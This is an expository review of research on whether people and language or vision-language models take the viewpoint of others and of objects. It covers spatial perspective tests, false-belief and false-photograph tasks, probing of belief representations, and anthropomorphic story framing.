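The psychologists Tversky and Hard showed people a photograph of two objects on a table and asked where one was in relation to the other. Most people answered from their own side. When the photograph also included a person, 22% answered from that person's side if the person was looking at one of the objects, and 29% if the person was reaching for it. Furlanetto, Cavallo and colleagues (2013) describe these results in *Through your eyes* and add their own, using short videos. They showed 120 students in Turin a carton of milk and a full glass on a table, with 30 students seeing each version of the video, and asked where the carton was in relation to the glass. When a man sat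 behind the table looking down, 30% answered from his side. This rose to 37% when he turned to look at the glass and 43% when he also reached for it. With no man in the video, only one student gave the answer that would be correct from the far side.

In a second study, with 405 students, 51% took the man's viewpoint when he reached for the glass without looking at it, compared with 41% when he looked first. The difference was only marginally significant, but it fits the explanation Furlanetto and colleagues favour: people adopt someone's viewpoint to work out what that person is doing, and a reach without a look is harder to interpret. They also cite a finding that people adopt the viewpoint of simple geometric shapes if the shapes seem to act intentionally, much as viewers of the moving triangles attribute goals to them.

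We can learn little about ordinary objects from this comparison, though, because nothing faced the table from the far side in the version without the man. If the researchers had put an armchair there, turned towards the milk, they could have tested whether an object's having a front is enough to make anyone take the viewpoint from its side. I would be surprised if many people did this for an armchair, but the videos don't provide evidence either way.

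### Dots, arrows and minerals

Researchers have also replaced the person with an object in the dot-perspective task, which measures how quickly people respond. In the standard version, participants see a picture of a room with red dots on its walls and a computer-drawn person, or avatar, standing in profile in the middle. On some trials they report how many dots they see, and on others how many the avatar sees. If two dots are on the wall the avatar faces and one is on the wall behind her, she sees two and the participant sees three. People report their own count more slowly and less accurately in this case than when all the dots are in front of the avatar, even though the question isn't about what she sees. Psychologists call this altercentric interference.

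The mentalising explanation is that people automatically work out what the avatar sees, and the number of dots she sees competes with the number they see. The "submentalising" explanation is that her face and body draw attention to the side of the room they point to, which makes it harder to count the dots on both sides. In this case, people work out nothing about her mind. If people are mentalising, an object should interfere only if they think it can see, whereas if they are only following a direction, any object that clearly points one way should interfere about as much as a person does.

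When researchers replaced the avatar with an arrow, they found similar interference. Two papers question whether this is good evidence for submentalising. People draw arrows to tell one another where to look, so participants may treat an arrow as having something like a viewpoint, as Westra, Terrizzi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond avatars and arrows*. In *Spontaneous Perspective Taking in Humans?*, Cole, Atkinson and colleagues (2017) object that an arrow and an avatar could slow people down for different reasons. An earlier control, a rectangle, interfered less than an avatar, but a rectangle doesn't point anywhere, which could explain the difference.

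Other experiments keep the avatar but change what she can see. One team gave her goggles and found interference only when participants believed that the goggles were transparent, but a second team failed to replicate this. In earlier work, Cole and other researchers put a barrier between the avatar and the dots, and the interference stayed the same. In one of their 2017 experiments, which used other tasks, participants identified a letter on the avatar's shoulder while a letter off to one side distracted them. If they were taking her viewpoint, the second letter should have distracted them more when she was facing it, but it didn't.

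The same paper also reports evidence against submentalising. Participants were no faster to respond to a target on the side the avatar faced, although a brief change in brightness on that side did speed them up. So the avatar didn't seem to shift their attention. However, the target appeared at most a tenth of a second after the avatar, and other researchers think such a shift may take three tenths of a second.

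Westra and colleagues avoided both people and arrows by putting an unfamiliar object in the room. They told some participants that it was an alien called Dax, and others that it was a mineral with one side labelled as its front. The alien and the mineral differed only in colour, and the colours were swapped for some participants. On trials about the object, the alien group reported how many dots Dax could "see", and the mineral group reported how many were "in front of" the mineral.

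The table gives the scores for trials in which participants reported their own view. Each score is the reaction time in milliseconds divided by the proportion of correct answers, so a higher score is worse. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

| Experiment | Object | Trials about the object's view? | Same number of dots | Different number | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
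| 1 | Alien | Yes | 765 | 785 | 20 |
| 2 | Alien | Yes | 775 | 831 | 56 |
| 2 | Mineral | Yes | 784 | 841 | 57 |
| 3 | Mineral, no mention of aliens | Yes | 733 | 777 | 44 |
| 4 | Alien | No | 699 | 709 | 10 |
| 4 | Mineral | No | 832 | 832 | 0 |

In the second experiment, the mineral interfered as much as the alien. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by about 91 to 1. Participants had learned about both and might have confused them, but the mineral still interfered in the third experiment, where participants were told nothing about an alien. So far, the results favour submentalising.

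In the fourth experiment, participants reported only their own view, and the interference disappeared for both objects. The researchers think the interference had come from having to attend to the object's direction on one trial and ignore it on the next. This switching can't fully explain the effect for people and arrows, which have caused interference in other studies without it. Westra and colleagues conclude that neither explanation is right as it stands. They suggest that a thing's direction interferes when it seems relevant, either because the thing is familiar, like a person or an arrow, or because the task has just made its direction matter.

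One reason for caution is that the researchers excluded 30 of 108 participants from the second experiment and 24 of 63 from the third for making too many mistakes. Also, reading that something is an alien may affect people less than watching it behave like one. In an earlier experiment they describe, an unfamiliar object did draw children's and adults' attention in the direction it faced, but only after it had responded to someone as a social partner would.

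People can keep track of what is in front of a mineral, and in some conditions this disrupts their own count as much as an alien's view does. This doesn't show that they think the mineral sees. A different measure is whether someone adopts a thing's viewpoint when describing a table, and on that measure a person's apparent intentions did seem to matter.

### Models and the camera's side

Most tests of vision-language models specify which viewpoint to use, so they measure whether a model can adopt a viewpoint, whereas the human experiments measure whether people do so without being asked.

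Lee, Zhang and colleagues introduced a test called COMFORT in 2024. They generated pictures of a basketball at 36 positions in a circle around each of ten things with a clear front, including a chair, a car, a laptop, a horse and a dog. A woman also stood in each scene. The researchers asked nine models whether, for example, the basketball was to the left of the car from the car's viewpoint, the woman's or the camera's.

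From the camera's viewpoint, the best model answered 86% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 78%. From the object's and the woman's viewpoints, every model was close to the 50% expected from guessing, with GPT-4o averaging 53% for the object's and 49% for the woman's. Some models scored exactly 47.2% from every viewpoint, which is the score for always answering "yes".

The researchers also asked questions that named no viewpoint. They compared each model's probability of answering "yes" with an ideal curve:

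ideal(θ) = (cos θ + 1) / 2

Here θ is the angle between the direction in the question and the ball's actual direction. The ideal is 1 when the two directions coincide, 1/2 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. The researchers calculated the curve separately for each frame of reference. On a scale of 100, GPT-4o's typical error was 35 for the camera's frame, 51 for the object's and 51 for the woman's.

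This is loosely comparable to Tversky and Hard's question, since the scene included a woman but the model wasn't told to take her viewpoint. Her presence seems to have influenced GPT-4o no more than the front of a car or a sofa did. Six other models came slightly closer to the woman's frame than to the object's, by 0.2 to 5.4 points. But the woman always faced right, while the objects faced left in some pictures and right in others, so the difference may have nothing to do with her being a person.

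Lee, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' tendency to use the camera's viewpoint comes from their training data, because people who write captions usually describe a picture from that viewpoint. A model could learn this habit without learning anything about which things have minds.

*Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (Lee, Je and colleagues, 2025) extended COMFORT and also used 3DSRBench, a set of questions about real photographs. It cites a finding by 3DSRBench's creators that recent models were near chance on questions from an object's viewpoint. In its own tests of left and right, seven general-purpose models did no better, scoring between 36% and 55% on the artificial scenes and between 2% and 41% on the photographs. GPT-4o scored 2%, which is far too low for guessing. This could be because it kept answering from the camera's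 side about viewers who were facing the camera, for whom left and right are reversed.

To test this pattern more directly, the team rendered 60 scenes, each from 20 camera angles. The models were almost perfect when the viewer in the scene faced the same way as the camera, but their accuracy fell quickly as the two directions diverged.

The team then handled the change of viewpoint for the model. Other vision programs located the objects in the picture and estimated which way the viewer faced. A further step recalculated the objects' positions relative to the viewer and drew them as coloured cubes, as the viewer would see them. The model only had to say whether, for instance, the red cube was to the left of the blue one. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 43% to 90% on the artificial scenes and from 35% to 73% on the photographs. It could evidently tell left from right, and had mainly been failing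 at the change of viewpoint.

### What a toy figure can see

*Beyond Recognition* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 144 pictures of a LEGO figure and one other object, such as a plant or a dog. The LEGO figure is itself an object, though it has a face. The researchers asked whether the figure could see the other object, which tests what psychologists call level 1 perspective-taking, and where the object was from the figure's perspective, which tests level 2.

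GPT-4o scored 88% when asked whether the figure could see the object, while the other models scored between 39% and 59%. When asked where the object was, GPT-4o scored 59% and the others between 20% and 40%. Most models also had trouble telling which way the figure faced. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, almost always answered "west". A model that gets the direction wrong will probably get the viewpoint wrong too, whatever it takes the figure to be.

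Claude 3 Sonnet was told to assume that the figure could see and had its eyes open, but in 39 of the 144 cases it insisted that a toy figure cannot really see. In these answers, the model denied the object a perspective in the sense of sight. The researchers counted them as errors, so the model's 39% score reflects both poor spatial reasoning and refusals to accept the premise. They report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely stopped rejecting the premise but still scored only 56%.

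### Giving a model the facing direction

In *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (January 2026), Leonard and Murray tried to teach LLaVA-1.5-13B, a fairly small model from 2023, to change viewpoint. Their main test showed an avatar with a cube and a sphere. Before the extra training, the model got every question right when the avatar faced roughly the same way as the camera, and every question wrong when the avatar faced the other way.

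The researchers added new tokens to the model's vocabulary that stood for positions and directions instead of pieces of words. Embodiment tokens recorded where a person's shoulders and hips were and which way the torso faced. If someone's right shoulder is further right in the picture than their left, they have their back to the camera, and their left and right match the camera's. Rotation tokens recorded each object's position and facing direction, so they could also represent a chair. The model first learned to produce the tokens from a picture, then to reason with them, and finally to answer directly.

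On the questions it had always got wrong, the model scored between 95% and 100% with embodiment tokens and 80% with rotation tokens. On 45 questions from 3DSRBench about people, animals and chair-like furniture, the original model scored 40%, the versions with embodiment tokens scored 54% and 57%, and the version with rotation tokens scored 62%.

Leonard and Murray attribute the last result to the fact that rotation tokens don't depend on a human body. The evidence for this is thin, because five percentage points on 45 questions is only about two answers, and a version that received the information about shoulders and hips as ordinary text scored 63%. More interestingly, the model reportedly answered correctly from the viewpoint of animals and furniture, even though every training picture contained exactly one person. What it learned from pictures of people seems to have carried over to at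 least some chairs, but the paper doesn't give separate scores for people, animals and furniture, so we can't tell how well.

The researchers also examined the original model's activations. Some units responded differently depending on whether the avatar faced the same way as the camera, and their responses changed gradually with the angle. About one unit in twenty would pass the statistical test by chance, so the gradual change is better evidence than the number of units that passed. If the model did represent the avatar's direction, it didn't use this information, since it still answered from the camera's side. All the avatars were human figures, so the analysis doesn't show whether the model represents a chair's direction in the same way.

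The newest models in these tests date from 2025, and several are much older. Newer models did better in Treger and Ullman's test of goals and may do better here too, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Matching a person with an object

None of these tests compares a person and an object in the same position, facing the same way, using the same question. COMFORT comes closest, but its woman and its objects differed in more than the direction they faced. The woman was an onlooker, so questions from her viewpoint were about how she would describe the ball's position relative to the car, while questions from the car's viewpoint were about where the ball was relative to the car's own front. The scores for objects also included the horse and the dog.

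A better test could start with the photographer's scene. The chair would face the camera with a ball beside it, and a second picture would show a woman standing in the chair's place, facing the same way. The researchers would turn the chair and the woman through the same angles, then ask whether the ball was on the chair's left in the first picture and on the woman's left in the second. They would then repeat the questions, adding "from the chair's viewpoint" or "from the woman's viewpoint". If a model did equally badly with the chair and the woman, its difficulty would be with the geometry. If it did worse with the chair only when the question mentioned a viewpoint, it would probably be taking "viewpoint" to imply sight.

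Even then, a chair and a woman look different, and a model may be better at telling which way a woman is facing. Westra's method would avoid this problem by showing the model the same unfamiliar shape each time, with a caption that identified its front and called it either a creature or a mineral. Any difference in the answers would then have to come from the caption.

Without a comparison of this kind, poor scores cannot show that models treat objects as lacking a viewpoint, because models can also do badly with a person's viewpoint. The models in COMFORT did about as badly from the woman's viewpoint as from the object's, and LLaVA failed every question about an avatar that faced the camera.

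## Knowledge and belief: whose point of view a model tracks

Being wrong requires a belief, so a chair that faces a window can't be wrong about what is in the street. For the same reason, psychologists usually test whether someone understands that other people have beliefs by telling them a story in which a character is mistaken.

### Sean's book

In a story from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Sean puts a book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back and wants to read. The reader knows the book is in the basket, but Sean should look in the box, where he left it.

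This is an "unexpected transfer" false-belief task. In the other common kind, "unexpected contents", someone finds a closed bag with the wrong label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and the reader has to say what that person thinks is inside.

A reader could answer both correctly without thinking about beliefs. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) notes that presuming the main character will make a mistake is enough. Researchers therefore add true-belief stories, in which Sean watches Anna move the book and so should look in the basket. Another check is to change a detail so that the character is no longer mistaken. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the popcorn bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original stories but failed altered ones like this.

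### Photographs and signs

An object can carry outdated information, much as Sean can. Suppose a camera on a shelf photographs the room while the book is in the box, and Anna then moves the book. The picture still shows the book in the box. To say where the book is in the picture, a reader has to set aside where it is now, as with Sean, but doesn't have to think about a mind.

The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik introduced this false-photograph task in 1990. Children watched someone take an instant photograph of a toy, and the toy was moved while the picture developed. Young children had at least as much trouble saying where the toy was in the picture as they had with false beliefs, which suggests that part of their difficulty with Sean has nothing to do with minds. Adults find the two kinds of story about equally easy. In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*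 (2023), people correctly answered 87% of questions about 16 stories involving mental states and 86% of questions about 16 photograph stories.

The name "false photograph" is slightly misleading, because the picture correctly shows where the book was when the photo was taken. Josef Perner and Susan Leekam, among others, have argued that this makes the photograph a poor match for a false belief, which is wrong about the present. In a false-sign task, which is a closer match, an arrow in a village points to the church, where the ice-cream van is parked. The van then drives to the school, but nobody turns the arrow, so it now gives the wrong location. The reader has to say where the van would be if the arrow were right.

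These are the natural tests for objects. If a chair took Sean's place, the last sentence would be something like "the chair thinks the book is in the", which is so odd that a model's answer would be hard to interpret. But a question about a photograph or an arrow is ordinary and has a correct answer. Comparing it with the question about Sean would also separate access to information from belief. For the photograph, a reader only has to track access. A reader who also attributes a belief to Sean will expect him, but not the photograph, to be surprised when the book turns up in the basket.

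No published study seems to put an object in Sean's place and test whether a language model treats it as having a belief. Researchers have given models false-photograph stories, but mainly as a comparison to help find the parts of a model that respond to beliefs. An object version of Sean's story would be easy enough to write, but for now the evidence comes from stories about people.

### How much language statistics explain

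Trott, Jones and colleagues turned 12 such scenarios into 192 passages. They varied whether the main character saw the move, which location the passage mentioned first, and which it mentioned last. Each passage ended either with a sentence like "Sean thinks the book is in the" or with one like "Sean goes to get the book from the". The measure was how much more probable the model found the starting location than the final one:

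log-odds = log₂ (P(box) / P(basket)) = surprisal(basket) − surprisal(box)

If the model gives "box" a probability of 0.4 and "basket" 0.1, the base-2 log-odds are 2. A positive value means the model favors "box", which is correct if Sean was in the kitchen and incorrect if he was watching.

GPT-3 was right on 74.5% of the passages and people on 82.7%, but the human figure depends on which participants are counted. The researchers recruited 1,156 people online and excluded all but 613, mostly for failing a check on where the object really was. Among everyone who named one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The researchers think 82.7% is the better estimate of how attentive people perform, which seems reasonable.

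In a follow-up study, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Fourteen of them responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model again scored 74.5%, but the average was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy tended to rise by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

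The researchers also tested whether people's answers could come from language statistics alone. They predicted each person's answer from a model's log-odds, then added whether the character had seen the move as a second predictor. This improved the predictions for all 41 models, so what these models had learned from text explains some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to what Sean knows. A stronger model might explain more, and the study left out the leading commercial ones.

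People and models were much more alike in their response to the word "thinks". Both were more likely to choose the starting location after "Sean thinks the book is in the" than after "Sean goes to get the book from the", even when Sean had watched the move. The effect in people was near the middle of the models' range. One explanation is that speakers tend to use "thinks" when they doubt that someone is right, and "knows" when they don't. Anyone who has read enough English could learn from the verb alone to expect a mistake. Researchers who asked a model what a camera "thinks" would have to allow for this, because the model might answer that the camera was wrong without attributing any belief to it.

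### When one character's mistake spreads

OLMo 2 13B did best on these passages, but a closer look makes its score less impressive. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, kept the stories but asked about the other character. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is gone, so she knows where it is, but he still thinks it is in the garage.

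When the passage ended with a sentence like "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to favour the garage. This preference was stronger if David had missed the move, and so wrongly believed the wine was still in the garage, than if he had seen it, although what David saw makes no difference to what Marta knows.

The model could identify where the wine was at the start and at the end, and that Marta had moved it. These abilities mostly appeared earlier in its training than success with false beliefs, as one would expect if it needed the facts of the story before it could work out who knew them. But it couldn't reliably identify who had originally put the wine in the garage, and gave Marta's name even though David was the character whose beliefs it predicted best. Rivière and colleagues call its picture of the situation incoherent. The model may have been responding more to the presence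 of a mistake in the story than to who had seen what.

Vision-language models can have the same problem in an extreme form. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GridToM, a test made from short videos of two agents moving around three rooms on a grid. An agent behind a closed door misses what happens next and ends up with a false belief, but if the door is open, the agent sees everything. The table shows how often people and some of the models answered correctly about the agent's belief, and how often they got both versions of a story right.

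| Who answered | Input | Door open (true belief) | Door closed (false belief) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | Video and text | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o | Video only | 69.6% | 30.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | Text only | 14.2% | 100% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Text only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text only | 84.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
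| Doubao 1.5 Pro | Text only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama's perfect score with closed doors is not evidence that it tracks the agent's point of view, because it also said that the agent was wrong every time the door was open. Li and colleagues suspect that models like this have learned the pattern of false-belief puzzles and apply it everywhere. When GPT-4o had only the video, it gave the answer that suits a fully informed agent 69.6% of the time, whether the door was open or closed, so the door made no overall difference to its answers.

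All of these models are now fairly old. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, tested 28 models on a game that would be hard to pass by recognising a familiar puzzle. The model plays a character in a room where people come and go and move things between a bag, a box and a basket. It learns which character will have to name the contents of one container, and a right answer earns that character's team a point. The model can tell someone something or ask them a question, either of which takes away half a point, or it can do nothing. If a teammate has to answer and was outside when the contents changed, the model should tell them what is there now. If the teammate already knows, it should do nothing.

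When they could not reason in writing, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance at working out what others knew. The most recent models did about as well as ten human players. Extra changes in what a character knew made these models less accurate, while extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had no consistent effect. This is some evidence that they tracked each character's knowledge rather than just following the story.

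The models were much worse at tracking what their own character knew. When that character had left the room and might have missed something, the model should have asked a teammate, but no model was notably better than chance at recognising this unless it could reason in writing first. Ackerman's human players recognised it without trouble. The text described only what happened while the character was in the room, and the models apparently treated that as everything that had happened.

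Newer models' success at these games makes them better candidates for a version with an object, because a model that confuses David's point of view with Marta's is unlikely to give a clear result about David and a photograph. That success doesn't measure how readily a model attributes minds to things, since a model can have either tendency without the other.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

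Correct answers don't show whether the model represents Sean's belief separately from the facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested this with probes in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions and not in others. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded activations at the last token from Mistral-7B-Instruct's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

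Many heads indicated whether the statement was true. Most were no better than chance at indicating Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers was over 80% accurate.

The 80% means more than it might seem to. There are four combinations, depending on whether Noor saw the swap and which milk the statement names:

| | "It contains oat milk" | "It contains almond milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor saw the swap | False, and she doesn't believe it | True, and she believes it |
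| Noor didn't see it | False, but she believes it | True, but she doesn't believe it |

Noor's belief matches the truth in the top row and is the opposite in the bottom row. This simple kind of probe adds up evidence, so if a head contained only two separate facts, whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement was true, the probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. A score above 80% suggests that the model had already combined the two facts. Some caution is needed because the score comes from the best of a great many heads.

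The probe may have found a representation of belief, or it may have found something more general about information going out of date, which would apply equally to labels, signs and photographs. If the pitcher had a label, and the coworker either changed it along with the milk or forgot to, working out what the label implied would take the same combination of facts as working out what Noor believes. Trying the same probe on stories about labels would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

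Zhu and colleagues also steered the model by adding the direction for "Noor believes this, and it is false". Its accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions and fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief ones. The share of stories for which it got both right rose from 31% to 58%. Adding a random direction, or the direction for Noor's belief alone, had almost no effect. The share with both right would not have nearly doubled if steering had only made the model more likely to answer that characters are wrong, so the model seems to use the information that the joint probe found.

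Li and colleagues did something similar with two vision-language models on GridToM. Their probes could separate correct pairings of viewpoint and belief from incorrect ones using heads from the middle layers to the last. Steering raised the share of stories on which LLaVA-Next-Video got both versions right from 0.8% to 22%. Qwen2-VL's score rose from 26.6% to 60.4% for open doors and stayed at about 97% for closed doors. The paper reports that Qwen2-VL got both versions right on 31.2% of stories, which can't be correct if the other two figures are, because they imply at least 57.8%. Either way, both models got both versions right far less often than people do.

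### Subtracting the photograph

Neuroscientists have long used false-photograph stories to find the parts of the brain that respond to other people's beliefs. They record brain activity during belief stories and photograph stories, then look for regions that are more active during the belief stories. Both kinds of story require remembering an outdated state of affairs, so the difference in activity should reflect what is specific to minds. Two teams have tried this comparison on language models and got different results.

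For *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a hundred new stories of each type. In one "photograph" story, a transit agency moves Route 9 an hour later after a bus schedule is printed, and the question is whether the bus departs earlier or later on the printed schedule. In 20 models, the researchers looked for the units (individual numbers in a model's activations) that differed most between stories about mental states and controls like this one. They then zeroed up to 1% of all units.

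Zeroing the units found with belief stories made the models worse at a range of tests about mental states, and slightly more so than zeroing the same number of units that had shown the least difference. This wasn't true of every other set of units the researchers tried. But removing the belief units did similar damage to entity tracking, which means following where things are as a text moves them around. That makes it harder to argue that these units are specific to minds. Comparing beliefs with bus schedules was meant to rule out this kind of tracking, but apparently it didn't do so completely.

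*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) found no special role for such units. The researchers used ten belief stories and ten photograph stories to select units in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. Removing the selected units from the language models lowered their scores on three false-belief tests no more than removing random units did. Removing units selected by comparing hard with easy arithmetic lowered the false-belief scores more than removing the "belief" units did.

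Ten stories of each kind is very few, and Tsvilodub and colleagues may have succeeded because they had many more. But they compared their units with the least responsive ones in the model, which makes a difference easier to find than a comparison with random units would. The two studies give little reason to think that anyone has found a part of a language model that handles Sean's beliefs but not an old bus schedule.

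### Pronouns that depend on who knows

Pronouns can be used to test for perspective without asking about beliefs. In "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment", nearly all readers take "she" to be Sally. If Mary asks her tutor instead, they tend to take "she" to be Mary. The grammar and readers' general preference for linking a pronoun to the subject are the same in both cases, but the sentences differ in who is likely to have the information. A daughter can say whether she understood her homework, while a tutor is in a good position to judge whether Mary did. Until recently, language models mostly failed to reproduce this pattern.

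This test is hard to adapt to objects in English. If Mary asks her phone whether "it" understood, the pronoun reveals the answer. French works better because *elle* can mean "she" or refer to anything with a feminine noun, such as a factory (*une usine*). French also has expressions whose use seems to depend directly on perspective.

These are reflexives, the French counterparts of "herself" and "itself". A reflexive normally needs its antecedent, the word it refers back to, close by. "Mary admires herself" is fine, but in "Mary thinks that Tom admires herself" the antecedent is too far away. There are exceptions, as in "Mary was furious. That picture of herself in the paper was ten years old." Many linguists think such exceptions are possible only if the sentence presents things from the antecedent's point of view, here Mary's.

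The exceptions make the normal rule hard to study, because when a reflexive refers to a person, a linguist can't easily tell whether it follows the rule or is an exception based on that person's perspective. In *Anaphor Binding: What French Inanimate Anaphors Show* (2016), Isabelle Charnavel and Dominique Sportiche proposed solving this problem by studying reflexives that refer to inanimate things. Inanimate things have no perspective, so these reflexives must follow the normal rule.

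On Charnavel and Sportiche's account, the French for "Marie benefits from the fact that the village depends on her" can use the reflexive *elle-même* for "her", even though Marie is outside the clause about the village, provided that the speaker is presenting the fact as Marie sees it. If a factory takes Marie's place, the speaker has to use plain *elle* instead. The reflexive is fine when its antecedent is in the same clause, as in "the factory depends on itself". They found the same kind of contrast with *son propre* ("its own" or "her own"), and concluded that a reflexive that doesn't depend on perspective needs its antecedent within roughly the smallest part of the sentence that has its own subject.

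This argument about grammar has as a premise that things lack a perspective, so it can't also prove that they lack one. But if the account is right, French speakers distinguish between Marie and the factory whenever they choose between *elle* and *elle-même* in such a sentence, even if they have never wondered whether a factory has a point of view.

The same sentences would test whether a language model has learned the distinction. If it has, *elle-même* should have a higher surprisal after the factory than after Marie, and the gap should be larger than for plain *elle*. Even then, the model might have learned only that such reflexives usually refer to people. The painting that narrates Otten's novel would be a better test case than either Marie or the factory, because it is inanimate and has a perspective. If perspective matters rather than animacy, a distant reflexive should be able to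 refer to the painting.

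## Objects as characters: how anthropomorphic framing changes predictions

Otten's novel gives a painting a perspective by making it the narrator. A writer can do the same for almost any object in a sentence or two, for instance by having a kettle complain about its morning. Anthropomorphic framing is wording or story context that presents an object as a character that thinks, feels or acts. It is useful for studying language models because the context can change while the noun stays the same. If a model's predictions about a peanut change after four sentences of story, the change must come from the story and not just from what the model has learned about peanuts.

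### A yacht in therapy and a peanut in love

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) recorded the electrical activity of Dutch students' brains while the students listened to stories. The researchers measured the N400, a negative swing in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. Every content word produces one, and it is larger when the word is harder to relate to what came before.

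Their first experiment used 60 stories about a woman talking to either a man or an object. In one story, a psychotherapist sees a sailor with emotional problems, who bursts into tears and cries out that he is terrified of water. In the other version of that story, the patient is a yacht and everything else stays the same. In the first sentence of the stories, words like "yacht" produced a larger N400 than words like "sailor". The difference was gone by the third sentence, in which the therapist consoles the patient, and was still absent in the fifth.

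The verb "consoled" in the third sentence, which was new, also produced a larger N400 in the yacht's story than in the sailor's, but the verb "advised" in the fifth did not. The students apparently still found it slightly odd in the third sentence that someone would console a yacht, and had stopped finding such things odd by the fifth. This suggests that they had not just got used to hearing the word "yacht". The evidence is modest, because the difference for "consoled" reached significance only in a later part of the recording than the one used for the main analysis.

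The second experiment ruled out repetition more convincingly. In each of its 60 stories, an object behaved like a person. In one, a dancing peanut with a big smile sang about a girl he had just met and was crazy about. The 42 students then heard either "the peanut was in love" or "the peanut was salted", and neither description had occurred earlier in the story. Across the stories, descriptions like "salted" produced a larger N400 than descriptions like "in love".

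That was a problem for theories in which listeners first work out a sentence's meaning from its words alone and only then consider the story around it. If that were right, listeners should always have some initial trouble with "the peanut was in love," because peanuts don't fall in love.

Afterwards, almost all the students said they had imagined the objects as cartoon characters, with emotions and possibly arms, legs and a face. One had assumed that "the peanut" was a person's nickname. These reports are better evidence than the N400 that the students gave the peanut a perspective, since the N400 only measures how easily a word fits. Nieuwland and Van Berkum also suspected that genre mattered. Once people realise they are listening to something like a cartoon, they may accept a crying yacht because cartoons contain such things.

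### What a story does to a model's surprisal

Words with high surprisal for a language model tend to produce a large N400 in people, so researchers can repeat these experiments on models by measuring surprisal. In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) tested ten English models this way. The models were released between 2019 and 2023 and ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters.

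The first tests covered typical animacy, using pairs of sentences such as "Naomi had cleaned a fork" and "That book had cleaned a fork". A model was right if it gave the sensible sentence a higher probability. The models scored over 80% on a thousand of these pairs, and some did better than people, who scored about 87%. On another thousand pairs, such as "Lisa was kissed by the boys" and "Lisa was kissed by the blouses", the models scored about 80% and people 86%.

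A model could do well on these pairs just by learning that "book" rarely comes before "had cleaned", without tracking whether a particular book was animate. The researchers therefore turned to atypical animacy, where one particular thing is animate although things of its kind normally aren't. They translated the Dutch stories into English and measured the surprisal of the main character's name at its first, third and fifth mentions.

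In one story, a nurse talks to either a sailor or an oar that has been in a violent boating accident. At first, surprisal was much higher for the oar than for the sailor in all the models. By the third mention, it had fallen steeply for both and the two were close together. The oar's surprisal was still significantly higher in most models, but people's responses to the two no longer differed. Only the largest models had fully adapted by then. Four Dutch models given the original stories still showed a significant difference at the fifth mention.

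As with the students, repetition might explain the drop. Models of this type develop components that copy earlier words, so "oar" becomes more predictable once it has appeared. The researchers avoided this problem by testing new adjectives, as in the peanut experiment. In one story, a girl sits next to a diamond who tells her that he likes eating erasers and singing songs. The story ends with either "The diamond was quite foolish" or "The diamond was quite valuable". For every model, adjectives like "foolish" were on average less surprising than adjectives like "valuable". For the large models, this was true of over 90% of the stories. When the models read only the last sentence, the result was reversed.

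The models adapted less well in a test based on a 2019 study by Megan Boudewyn and colleagues, which used 120 stories. One begins with either a lucky peanut or a lucky fellow who has a big smile on his face, and the next sentence calls him "amazed". In people, the N400 to the peanut's story fell sharply between "smile" and "amazed". In the models, surprisal stayed the same or rose for the fellow and fell only slightly for the peanut, so the first sentence had apparently prepared them less well than it prepared people. The gap between peanut and fellow shrank, especially in the larger models, but remained significant in all of them.

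The larger models generally came closer to the human pattern, and today's models are far stronger than any of these, so they may well match it.

### How much the surrounding words explain

The peanut's story contains words like "singing", "girl" and "crazy", which often occur near "in love" whoever the story is about. *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2023) tested whether these associations are enough to produce the effect, using the original Dutch stories, six Dutch language models and three sets of static word vectors, which don't change with context.

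With the word vectors, they averaged the vectors of all the words before the ending to get a single vector c, and then calculated its distance from the vector w of the ending:

distance = 1 − (c · w) / (‖c‖ ‖w‖)

A small distance means the ending tends to occur in the same sorts of text as the words in the story. The average doesn't depend on the order of the words, so it would be the same if the girl had sung about the peanut. It therefore can't represent who did what, let alone that the peanut is a character with feelings.

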